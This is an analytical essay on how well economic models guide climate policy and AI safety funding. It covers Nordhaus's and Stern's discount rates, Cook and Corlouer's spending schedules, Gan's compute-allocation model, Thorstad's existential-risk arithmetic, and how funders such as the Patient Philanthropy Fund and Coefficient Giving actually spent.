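Defenders such as Metcalf and Stock (2017) reply, in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, that the US agencies and legislators who design climate policy need a numerical value for the harm from carbon to evaluate that policy and put it into practice. An agency that refuses to pick a value still has to decide whether a rule is worth its cost, and leaving the harm out of the calculation amounts to valuing it at zero. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* treats Pindyck's criticisms as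 important but does not accept all his conclusions, and says that opponents of climate policy have misread them.

This reply shows why an agency needs a number, but not that the number should come from a model. Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, considered whether expert judgment could replace the models. For AI safety spending, the inputs already are expert judgment, so the choice is between asking someone for a spending rate and asking for the beliefs behind it. Separate beliefs are easier to correct. When FTX failed, anyone could replace $32,300 million with $15,300 million and run Cook and Corlouer's program again. An expert who had only recommended 12% a year would have had to work out how much of that figure depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune.

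Pindyck's warning about false precision applies to both fields, but the evidence for their inputs differs. For climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could draw on 22 published studies in 2007. They suggested an average of 2.5 to 3°C, with about a 5% chance of more than 7°C. Pindyck thought even these figures overstated what scientists knew. No such studies exist for the productivity of AI safety research, and the only value available is one that Gan worked out from an example.

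One way to avoid false precision is to replace each guess with a probability distribution, as Cook did in November 2022. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, discusses this as one way people have tried to rescue the climate models. Using distributions adds no evidence, because someone has to guess them too, but it can change the advice. With distributions, Cook's best two-step schedule spent about 8% a year until 2030, compared with 12% for single values in the medium case with a 2040 median. Part of the difference may come from the fire alarm, which the version with distributions included and the main results did not.

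## Do the models show which disagreements decide the advice?

A model whose inputs are mostly guesses may still show which guesses matter. The best-documented case is in climate economics, where an economist ran his own model with his opponent's assumption and published the results.

### Stern's discount rate in Nordhaus's model

In late 2006, the British government published the Stern Review, which called for urgent and deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, asked why its advice differed so much from earlier studies' advice. The two economists' rates, 5.5% and 2%, are for discounting money. Each combines a rate for discounting welfare, δ, with an allowance for future people being richer. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year. In DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, δ started at 3% a year and fell to about 1% over three centuries.

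Nordhaus changed δ alone, and then changed δ together with the curvature θ, which here measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. The prices are per ton of carbon, so dividing them by 3.67 gives the price per ton of carbon dioxide:

| Model and settings | δ | θ | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Nordhaus's settings | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $17.12 |
| DICE, Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
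| DICE, Stern's δ and a higher θ | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |
| The Stern Review's own model | 0.1% | 1 | $311 |

Using Stern's δ in DICE raised the carbon price about ninefold. Because most climate damage comes late, the direction of this change restates the input, but its size does not. The increase accounts for about half of the dollar gap between DICE's original $17 and the Review's $311. Nordhaus could not explain the remaining factor of two because the Review used a different model that outsiders could hardly analyze. He added that when δ is close to zero, the results become extremely sensitive to every other input.

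The run with a higher θ is more informative. Nordhaus calculates that the Review's growth forecast would raise yearly consumption per person from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200. An extra dollar for people that rich counts 8% as much as a dollar today if θ is 1, and about 0.35% as much if θ is 2.25. So two people who agree that future welfare matters almost as much as ours can still disagree about the carbon price by a factor of eight.

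Nordhaus chose 2.25 because it makes the model match observed returns on capital. The equation is the same as in the simplest spending model, r = δ + θ × g, except that g is now the growth of consumption. If capital returns 5% and consumption grows at 2%, then θ = 1 requires a δ of 3%, while a δ of zero requires θ = 2.5. With the same growth, Stern's pair gives a return of 2.1%. In DICE, adopting that pair for the whole economy would nearly double the world's saving rate and cut present consumption by about 14%. Nordhaus took this as a reason to reject the pair. Someone who thinks that market returns shouldn't determine ethical weights can reply that people save too little.

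The third run therefore shows that the disagreement over markets and ethics is about δ and θ together. A reader who saw only the two carbon prices could not have known this, and might easily have supposed that Stern had scientific evidence that climate change would be worse.

Finding the disagreement that decides the advice gave later researchers something specific to work on. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest use the long-run behaviour of interest rates to pick a single pair of values for δ and θ. Their evidence persuades only people who accept markets as a guide, so it cannot end the dispute. In a presentation on climate and energy policy, Hogan cites a 2024 paper by Barrage and Nordhaus for the claim that discount rates still explain most of the differences between estimates of the carbon price.

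Even in DICE, though, the discount rate is decisive only if the rest of the model stays as Nordhaus built it. Dietz and Stern (2014) kept δ high and still obtained strong controls on emissions by letting the model determine economic growth, having damage rise more steeply with warming, and giving more weight to climate risk. Someone who had varied only δ and θ would have wrongly concluded that strong early action requires Stern's ethics.

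### What is it worth to settle a dispute about AI timelines?

People who work on AI risk argue a great deal about when AGI will arrive. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the larger spending model to calculate what a funder would gain from getting the answer right. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039, which was the Metaculus forecast at the time. He found the best schedule for each, and then the discounted chance of success if the funder follows one schedule and the other timeline is correct. With safety of medium difficulty, the results were:

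| | Short timeline is correct | Medium timeline is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who moves from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changes schedule to match, gains 20% (from 0.178 to 0.213). The reverse move gains 35% (from 0.127 to 0.172). Cook's summary instead gives 40% for moving to the short timeline and 20% for moving to the medium one. He probably swapped the two figures, because he writes in his analysis that people who are very confident in short timelines have more to gain. That direction makes sense because a funder who spends quickly has little money left if AGI comes late, while one who spends slowly has at least done some of the research if AGI comes early.

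These percentages apply to someone who has already discovered a large mistake. Before investigating, a funder has to multiply the gain by the chance of discovering one. Suppose a funder follows the medium schedule and gives the short timeline a 5% chance. If the short timeline is correct, learning this raises the chance of success by 3.5 percentage points. The expected gain is 5% of that, or less than 0.2 percentage points.

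Knowing which timeline is correct helps a funder most when the two schedules look equally good. If these were the only possible schedules, that would happen at a 56% chance of the short timeline. Knowing the answer would then add about 2 percentage points to the funder's expected success, an increase of 11%. This estimate is too high because a compromise schedule would do better than either extreme, even without the answer.

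Cook also found that changing one's credence in the short timeline by less than 10 percentage points gains little or nothing, and that even a move from 40% to 60% gains very little. This is partly predictable, because small changes to the schedule make almost no difference near the best schedule of any smooth model. But it also shows that resolving a disagreement may not be worthwhile even when it decides the advice. In the two-schedule example, the funder switches from slow to fast spending at 56%. A funder who moves from 55% to 58% and switches gains only 0.14 percentage points, because both schedules are almost equally good near the switching point.

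On these figures, funders should not spend much time arguing over whether short timelines have a 45% or 50% probability. Research that might overturn someone's near certainty is worth more, especially if that person is already giving up growth to act on a short timeline. Cook compares the largest gains with what the whole community could gain by moving from its current spending to the best schedule. He also notes that spending in 2022 was well below the best level even under the medium timeline, so funders could raise it without settling the dispute.

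The gains are largest when safety is hard and smallest when it is easy, because in the easy case funders do well on almost any schedule. In the alternate model, where the community builds capacity, moving to the medium timeline gains 45%, compared with 35% in the main model, because capacity grows faster than money and using it early gives up more growth. Moving to the short timeline gains 18%, slightly less than in the main model. Cook was less confident in these results than in his earlier ones, and expected smaller gains if the funder is also uncertain about the other inputs.

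In Cook's model, timelines affect only the schedule. In practice they also affect what kind of research people should do, which was the choice Cotton-Barratt studied. Because the model represents all research with a single number, it leaves out the benefit of choosing better projects and may understate the value of accurate timelines.

### Who should give up computing power?

People already disagreed about timelines when Cook modelled them. A model can also reveal a crux that few people were discussing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the 18-month scenario from his work on risk ceilings. An AI company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research (which makes AI more powerful), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If a regulator wants more safety research, the extra computing power must come from either customers or capability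 research.

Taking computing power from capability research slows AI development. This gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, so taking a unit from capability research cuts the total hazard by 25% more than taking one from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research releases when development ends.

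Gan compares the two sources at a point where customers have already given up enough to raise safety research to 14.8%, which leaves them with 35.2%. The effects of one more percentage point for safety are as follows, with customer services measured on an index:

| Source of the extra point | Services lost | Cut in total hazard | Cut per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
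| Capability research, if customers can later use all the released computing power | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

Capability research is the better source as long as taking a point from it causes a loss of less than about 0.49, which is 1.25 times the loss from taking a point from customers. Waiting for better models accounts for 0.30 of that limit. The other 0.19 is what customers lose because development ends later, and they would lose that much if the end of development improved their services by 34%. Services rise with the square root of computing power, so a 34% improvement takes about 1.8 times as much computing power, which would raise the customers' share from 35.2% to 63.5%.

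Gan's threshold is 63.5%. If customers will have more than that share of the computing power once development ends, the computing power for the extra safety research should come from them now. If they will have less, some should come from capability research as well. Customers would end up with 95% if they could use all the computing power that capability research frees up, and with 45% if they could use none of it.

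Few people who argue about slowing AI down would say the decision depends on the later use of spare chips. The model also shows that some familiar disagreements do not matter here. The threshold stays between about 60% and 64% whether development takes 9, 18 or 36 months, and it is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5% or 75%. That last result follows from the way he scales the numbers down, as in his paper on risk ceilings. It is still useful, because two people who disagree about the danger can agree on who should pay.

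Other inputs move the threshold so far that spare computing power stops mattering:

| Change to the baseline | Threshold | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on the use of released computing power |
| Curvature of customer services is 0.25, not 0.5 | 42.9% | Customers |
| Curvature of customer services is 0.75 | 239.9% | Capability research too |
| Capability research starts with 35%, not 50% | 46.6% | Customers |
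| Capability research starts with 65% | 97.4% | Capability research too |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their services, not 11.5% | 106.5% | Capability research too |

With the other inputs at their baseline values, the question about spare chips decides the advice only if capability research starts with between 42% and 64% of the computing power. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of this was capability research, then capability research should give up the computing power, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. But the figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

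The evidence on curvature supports the same conclusion. Gan cites estimates that customers use slightly more than 1% more AI services when the price falls by 1%. In his model, this implies a curvature just below 1, which puts the threshold far above 100%. He cautions that these are short-run estimates and that customers may respond more over time. Still, the crux in his baseline may not be the crux for a real company.

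### Early safety work and the growth models

Gan also concludes that the extra safety research should come early relative to serving customers. In the best schedule he found with customers paying, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A constant share with the same loss to customers leaves it at 58%.

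Growth models such as Aschenbrenner's can lead to the opposite advice from Gan's, with society moving resources into safety as it grows richer. Gan traces the difference to three of his own assumptions. They include valuing a unit of customer services equally at every date, whereas people in the growth models give up consumption more willingly as they get richer. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when development does, so knowledge gained near the end comes too late to reduce much of the risk.

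The remaining assumption is that safety research depends on its share of the computing power and not on the amount. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a 10% share after a year is four times as large as a 10% share at the start. Customers would get services worth twice as much from the later share, even before allowing for better models, but safety research would produce no more knowledge with it. Customers therefore lose the least if the share is taken from them at the beginning.

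Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If safety research grew with the square root of its computing power, this last reason for starting early would disappear, but the others would remain. If danger continued after development ended, the case for early work would weaken but not reverse. Under the growth models' view of richer consumers, however, the direction of the advice also depends on how the customers' own share changes over time.

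The equations also show how strong one of the reasons to wait would have to be. Ord argued that people understand a risk better when it is closer, which should make later research more productive. In Gan's baseline, this can outweigh the reasons to start early only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the 18 months, and even that may not be enough. On these assumptions, someone who expects stronger AI systems to double the productivity of safety research should still favour early work, while someone who expects a tenfold gain may not.

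Gan's work is the strongest support for the claim that models show which disagreements decide the advice. Two kinds of model give opposite advice about timing, and Gan identifies the assumptions that separate them and estimates roughly how much each one matters. He can't say which assumptions are true, but the two sides know what they would have to argue about.

### Disagreements that a model leaves out

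The curvature of some benefit decided the advice in Nordhaus's and Gan's models, as it had in Cotton-Barratt's. These curvatures measure different things, so no single study could settle them all. But the modellers all picked a form that was easy to work with. Nordhaus had used the logarithm since the early 1990s because his software could not solve the model with other forms, and Gan's square root gives him explicit formulas.

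Diminishing returns exist whether or not anyone models them, so it is useful that the models show how much the shape of those returns matters. But a modeller who never varies that shape will misidentify which disagreements decide the advice. For example, someone who tested only logarithmic value in the simplest spending model would wrongly conclude that disputes about investment returns are irrelevant.

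A quantity missing from the model is harder to detect. Cook's funder maximises the discounted chance that AGI goes well, so every success counts the same apart from the discount. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that the value of a future without an AI takeover depends on when AGI arrives. A later arrival improves that future by giving society more time to handle the other problems that AGI brings, but worsens it by making authoritarian countries more likely to control much of it.

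In Cook's table, the probability of a short timeline at which the funder should switch to fast spending rises from 56% to 72% if the future after a late AGI is twice as valuable as the future after an early one. If it is half as valuable, the threshold falls to 39%. A funder who gives the short timeline a 60% chance should therefore spend quickly according to Cook's objective, but slowly if a late AGI leads to a future twice as good. The relative value of the two futures is a crux for this funder, and experimenting with Cook's inputs for money, research and difficulty would not have revealed it.

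Gan's and Cook's models also leave out what superintelligence could do for people who are alive now. Bostrom counts this benefit and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Gan's regulator minimises the hazard within fixed limits on delay and lost services, and Cook's funder cares only about success. Someone who shares Bostrom's view could accept every number in both models and still reject their advice.

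Critics can add what is missing from a model if they can inspect and change it. Dietz and Stern did this with DICE, which is small and well documented, but Nordhaus could not do it with the Stern Review's model. In Cook's program the fix is sometimes easy. If each year of delay before AGI makes the future 1% more valuable, a user can lower the discount rate from 2% to 1% and get the right schedule. But the user has to notice the omission first, and nothing in the program's list of inputs points to it.

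## Does writing an argument as a model catch mistakes?

Thorstad found that, if the risk per century is constant, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times the value of one century, however high the risk is. This conflicts with an argument often made by people who want to reduce existential risk, that the work is enormously valuable because the risk is so high. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date.

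The model behind this result, which Ord devised, adds up the value of every future century, v, times the chance of surviving that long when each century carries a risk r:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

If humanity gets through this century, it gains v and then faces the same future again, which makes v/r in total. Halving this century's risk therefore gives these results:

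| Risk per century | Chance of surviving this century | Value if humanity survives it | Gain from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rises from 80% to 90% | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | Rises from 98% to 99% | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | Rises from 99.8% to 99.9% | 500v | 0.5v |

When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity then has less time left to enjoy.

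In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad tries several changes that might rescue the original argument. Measuring the cut in percentage points instead of proportions weakens it further, because a one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Making later centuries more valuable doesn't help either. If the Nth century is worth N² times as much as the present one, a 10% cut is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20% and 49,950v at 0.2%. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk is 20%.

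Thorstad also concludes that reducing risk may have only modest value, but this is easier to dispute. One reader of the forum version objected that a civilisation using a large share of the sun's energy could make each century more than a billion times as valuable as ours. If every later century is worth a billion v, a 10% cut in risk is worth about 80 million v when the risk is 20% and 98 million v when it is 2%. On these numbers, reducing risk is astronomically valuable, but a higher risk still doesn't make it more valuable.

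### If the danger will pass

The usual reply is that the risk is high now and will fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, counting this one, and let V_safe be the expected value of the future after it. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

The first part is always less than v, so any very large value has to come from the second. With a risk of 20% a century during the dangerous period, a 10% cut is worth:

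| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

Thorstad concludes that the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The formula also shows when people are right that a higher risk makes the work more valuable. The term r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk always makes the same proportional cut more valuable. If it lasts five, this is true only up to a risk of about 20% a century, a limit that would be hard to find without algebra.

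Thorstad thinks the danger probably won't pass in this way, and that the non-AI arguments for expecting it to are too weak. But another reader replied that his conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never reach a safe state, and the formula supports this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut is then worth 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is 21 times its value if the risk is certain to stay constant. If the chance of reaching safety is 50%, the cut is worth about 100v.

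A different objection sounds just as plausible but fails. A reader argued that the risk cannot be constant, because a civilisation that has survived 79 centuries has probably faced a low risk all along. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 1% in every century. The average risk is 10.5% now and about 3% among civilisations that survive ten centuries, so it does fall, as the reader said. But halving this century's risk is worth 0.5v in either case, so it is worth 0.5v to someone who doesn't know which is true. Another commenter explained that the mistake is to combine the large cut in risk from a world that stays dangerous with the long future from a world that was always safe.

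Plain language could have exposed the gap in the original argument. A reader pointed out that estimates such as Ord's cover only this century, while the forum version defined pessimism as a belief about the risk per century. Thorstad agreed that the wording was misleading. He had tried defining pessimism as a belief about this century, but then he had to keep mentioning the assumption of constant risk, which "kinda ruined the punchline" because readers could see the solution coming. The model showed that the usual argument needs a premise people often leave out, and how much depends on that premise. It did not reveal a contradiction in Ord's beliefs, because he expects the danger to pass.

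The model doesn't include a choice of when to spend, so someone who accepts Thorstad's result might move money from AI safety to global poverty, but wouldn't need to reschedule the remaining safety spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model, for example, making every success a tenth as valuable doesn't change the best schedule.

### A mistake in the units

Models also introduce mistakes that a verbal argument could not contain. Trammell reviewed Cook and Corlouer's model after what he called a quick skim, barely reading some sections of the appendix. He thought this kind of work could be very valuable, but that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the fire alarm relative to before it seemed to him to depend on the unit of money.

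This happens because the equations raise research spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If we leave out the effect of earlier research, spending at a rate of $100 million a year produces these amounts:

| Unit of money | Research per year before the alarm | Research per year after the alarm | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 32% |
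| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 | 178% |

If the user counts in dollars, $100 million is almost useless after the alarm, but if the user counts in billions, it is more useful after the alarm than before. If both periods had the same exponent, changing the unit would multiply all the research by one factor, and the user could cancel that by rescaling the curve for the chance of success, but no single rescaling works when the exponents differ.

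Cook replied that this mistake does not affect the main results, because they assume no spending after the alarm. He is right, so the table of recommended schedules is unaffected. He added that the model's amounts are in millions and start in the thousands, so a lower power does reduce the returns, as he and Corlouer intended. This defence is weaker because, although it rules out the absurd result in the last row, the size of the reduction still depends on the unit. The estimates that an alarm raises the chance of success by 36% or 56% use these equations, so they remain in doubt.

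Cook also said he had not yet worked through Trammell's other criticisms. At least one of the published comparisons that don't involve an alarm has a similar fault, because the results for serial and parallel research depend on the unit of research.

To fix this, he proposed using the same power in both periods and multiplying the later research by a constant. If the constant is 0.5, money is half as productive after the alarm, whatever unit it is measured in.

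No corrected version seems to have appeared. In the version with uncertain inputs, posted on 29 November 2022, Cook treated returns after the alarm as the same as before. That removes the mismatch between the two powers, but only by dropping the assumption that money becomes less useful. He described the equations as unchanged. In December, he extended the model to study the value of accurate timelines. His list of posts from May 2025 includes one more after that, on small donors, but no correction. In a later comment, he called the treatment of the alarm "subtly problematic" but still had no corrected results.

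### Objections from the conclusion backwards

Other readers questioned the advice rather than the equations. One was torn over the claim that a better schedule could raise the community's impact by 5% to 35%. The reader thought it might be an easy win, or a small gain compared with fixing other mistakes. A third possibility was that spending so much more would clearly be a terrible idea, which would mean some part of the model was wrong, though the reader didn't know which.

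Another commenter suggested looking at the model's assumption that returns diminish gradually, since the reader seemed to think that much higher spending would achieve almost nothing, or do harm. The reader agreed that it might do harm, for example by giving effective altruism a reputation for wasting money. The reader also wondered whether funders were already paying for every project that seemed worthwhile, in which case there would be no good use for extra money.

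The model can't represent either possibility, because spending to the power 0.3 keeps rising as funders spend more. Raising this year's spending from 3% to 12% of the fund buys 52% more research this year. A reputation for waste would cancel that gain if it made all of this year's research about a third less productive, and a smaller loss would be enough if the damage lasted. Whether funders would suffer such damage depends on how people react, which the model leaves out.

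Cook and Corlouer knew about part of this problem. They wrote that funders seemed to lack both the capacity to vet projects and large, high-return projects to fund. They considered letting returns depend on how quickly spending had grown, so that a slow increase would achieve more than a sudden one, but thought this would make the model more complicated and harder to use.

Rejecting a conclusion and then searching for the faulty assumption is a sound way to reason, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. The equations shortened the search here because only a few of their terms describe what money buys. But people can always find something a model omits, and they may look only when they dislike the answer.

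In the alternate model, the community builds capacity, and its heaviest use of that capacity starts after the most likely year for AGI. One reader asked whether this result was absurd enough to refute the model. Fast growth in capacity can justify the result, and the shape of the timeline also makes it less strange. A log-normal curve through the Metaculus forecasts for 2030 and 2040 that Cook quoted peaks in about 2026, with only about 12% of the probability before the peak. A community that waits until just after the peak therefore still acts in time for most of the possible arrival dates.

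The objection would be stronger if the timeline were symmetrical, because half the probability would then come before the peak. So the reader's intuition doesn't refute the model, but it points to an assumption about the timeline's shape that few people would examine.

One reader made the better-aimed objection that a discount rate of 2% a year was far too high if it mostly represented dangers other than AI. At that rate, the chance that something makes the work useless by 2100 is about 79%. Cook supported his estimate with a synthesis of Metaculus forecasts that gave an 18% chance of a global catastrophe this century, or only about 0.25% a year. That is half the lowest rate in his own 90% interval. Unknown dangers, or the chance that somebody else solves the problem first, would have to account for the rest. Because a higher discount rate favours early spending, this gap weakens the model's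 case for spending faster.

### Who can check the equations?

The objections about reputation, the peak and the discount rate didn't require anyone to follow the mathematics. A reader who heard only "funders should spend much faster" could have raised the reputation objection. The other two needed a stated schedule and a stated rate, which informal arguments seldom supply. Finding the unit mistake did require someone to read the equations for the alarm and notice that their powers didn't match. Trammell, who builds similar models, saw this on a quick reading.

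Users can make a cruder check by entering all the money in another unit and seeing whether the advice changes. But switching from millions to thousands of dollars makes preparedness seven or eight times as large, because research and influence are calculated from spending, so users also have to divide the steepness of the success curve by about the same factor. Someone who doesn't know this will get different advice even with no alarm, and won't know whether the model or their use of it caused the change.

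Errors go unnoticed in verbal arguments too. Many people overlooked the missing premise about later centuries, though they could easily have understood it. But once somebody finds an error in an equation, others can work out which results it affects. The error here affects the estimates for the alarm but not the main schedules. Other mistakes were easy to trace for the same reason. For example, readers can spot Cook's apparent swap of two percentages only because he published the table they came from.

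An error can stay in the advice people read even after someone finds it, though. In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Cook had been a research analyst, still had a copy of Cook and Corlouer's text on its website with the original date and summary. That summary put the gain over a naive projection of current spending at 15% to 50%, while another copy put it at 5% to 35%. Trammell's detailed comments were in a separate document, linked from a forum discussion.

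Dickens writes in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* that a wrong model "might still be correct in the ways that matter". Readers who can follow the equations can check which results still hold after an error is corrected, but everyone else has to trust someone who has.

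## What have the models changed in practice?

A funder can act on a model's conclusions without checking its equations, so even a flawed model could have redirected a lot of money. To show that one did, we need a decision-maker who cites the model and a later decision that matches its conclusions. We also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the funder spending more because it has become richer.

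Climate economics has a case that meets this standard. The US working group on the social cost of carbon named the three models it ran to calculate its official figure. For timing models of existential risk, the closest case involves a small charitable fund.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

In January 2020, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, announced that it was considering a long-term fund (Founders Pledge, 2020). The fund would invest donations, perhaps for centuries, and make a grant only when there was a strong case that the grant would do more good than further investment. Founders Pledge wrote that recent research had largely prompted the idea, and named Trammell's early work on patient philanthropy and a forum post by the philosopher Will MacAskill.

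In his 2020 paper, Trammell concluded that patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Founders Pledge cited his work and then roughly followed his advice, opening a fund in November 2021 with Trammell on the management committee.

However, Founders Pledge based the launch on a different calculation, according to its *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). The calculation comes from its October 2020 report *Investing to give*, which compares giving now with investing for ten years and then giving. It multiplies three factors: the investment return, how reliably the money will still go to good causes, and how much more cost-effective the best grants will be by then. On average, investing came out nine times as good as giving now, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to almost 40 times.

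The report notes that shares typically double in value over a decade, before inflation. If the fund loses nothing and the factors are independent, later grants must be about 4.5 times as cost-effective to produce an average of nine. A 40% chance of a tenfold improvement and a 60% chance of no change would be enough. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed expected learning to be the strongest reason for later grants to improve, and many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold gain. The headline result therefore comes close to restating what the experts hoped people would learn. The same method gives an average of only 2.1 for donors who want to help people alive today, a goal that researchers have already learned more about.

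Trammell's results depend on other people's impatience. Founders Pledge treats this as a "wholly separate, theoretical argument" outside the three factors. The forum post *The case for investing to give later* likewise covers what one donor with less than $100 million should do over the next few years, and leaves the best rate for the whole community to Trammell's paper. A reader of the Founders Pledge announcement had already doubted that impatience was worth much to investors, arguing that safe investments have typically returned between −1% and 2% a year after inflation, and that the higher return on shares rewards risk, not waiting.

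Trammell's work probably put the fund on the agenda, but his formulas don't seem to have determined how it operates. Founders Pledge limits grants to less than 1% of the fund a year, and makes them mainly to build a track record. It plans to broaden the fund's investments at $10 million and make the fund independent at $100 million. In the discussion below *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Founders Pledge called such targets "somewhat arbitrary" and gave practical reasons for them. For example, private equity becomes feasible at roughly $10 million, and at $100 million the fund would be too much responsibility for the charity's board.

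The fund has made four grants:

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | Research on nuclear security funding | $2,000 |
| 2023 | Longview Philanthropy | A fund for reducing catastrophic risks | $2,000 |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK policy on AI and biotechnology | $2,600 |
| 2025 | METR | Measuring how fast AI capabilities advance | $5,393 |

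The fund's grants so far total $11,993. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page lists investments of $3,249,320, so the grants come to less than 0.4% of its holdings. By comparison, Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) says that its climate fund invested about $40 million in that year. Without new donations, the patient fund would take about 17 years to reach $10 million at a return of 7% after inflation. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* page no longer recommends the fund, but only because the organisation changed which charity evaluators it relies on.

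By 2024, some donors were reconsidering patience because of advances in AI. Founders Pledge advised them to divide their money between this fund and another that spends sooner. They could have got a more specific answer from Trammell's formula for a lone funder. Ord's 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years is about 4.5% a year. If money still saved when transformative AI arrives is useless, δ is at least 4.5%, and a lone funder with logarithmic value should spend at least 4.5% of its money a year instead of under 1%.

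But the fund isn't the only funder, and in Trammell's game a patient funder can do best by waiting while others spend, so the low rate may still be right. The 2024 review, however, defends the fund as a way to diversify and uses neither calculation.

### Why the largest AI safety funder sped up

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer urged funders to raise their yearly AI safety spending from at most 3% of their capital to at least 5%. Earlier estimates by Ben Todd and MacAskill had put the best rate at just over 1%. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the funder best placed to act on the new advice. Its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

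According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate" its giving. But Alexander Berger, the chief executive, cites no timing model in the letter. He writes that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He also says that by early 2025, better AI systems had made safety experiments easier, so the main limits on progress were money and talent rather than a lack of useful research directions.

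Tuna gives a similar account in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy. She says she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which they would eventually use up their fortune. She became convinced that AI was urgent by watching the evidence of progress accumulate and trusting the colleagues closest to it, rather than through any single argument.

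Greater wealth may explain part of the increase. GiveWell (2025), a charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that Good Ventures had more assets available and also wanted to spend them faster. If a funder's assets and grants both triple, its spending rate stays the same. The $157 million is 3.9% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed for AI safety, and 8.3% of the $1.9 billion that remained after FTX failed. Neither percentage is the current rate, because the fund has changed since 2022 and the $157 million leaves out work on AI governance, so we can't tell from them whether the rate has passed 5%.

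Coefficient Giving uses one idea from the timing models. Berger's letter describes the organization's traditional approach as trying to make the last dollar spent in each area do equal good. The simplest spending model applies the same rule to years instead of areas.

The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* shows how this works when a funder spends more. In 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark. If value is logarithmic in spending, halving that minimum is equivalent to doubling spending. The post attributes the change to wealth from AI companies and to short timelines. It acknowledges that Coefficient Giving did not specifically mention AI wealth but did warn that much of its expected funding depends on very volatile assets.

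Berger also discusses how much staff can manage, a limit that Cook and Corlouer left out to keep their model simple. Helping to start a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than giving more to an existing one, but it can allow much larger grants later. If he has to choose, he prefers that later growth to a large increase in AI giving in 2026. That growth is similar to building capacity in Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, but he bases his case for it on experience with past grants. He also sees a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and says he may rebuild an AI research team to help close it.

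FTX's failure could have reduced spending on AI safety even if every funder had immediately adopted the new minimum of 5% a year. Before the bankruptcy, 3% of $4 billion was $120 million a year. Afterwards, 5% of $1.9 billion was $95 million. This comparison assumes that AI safety lost money in proportion to the whole movement.

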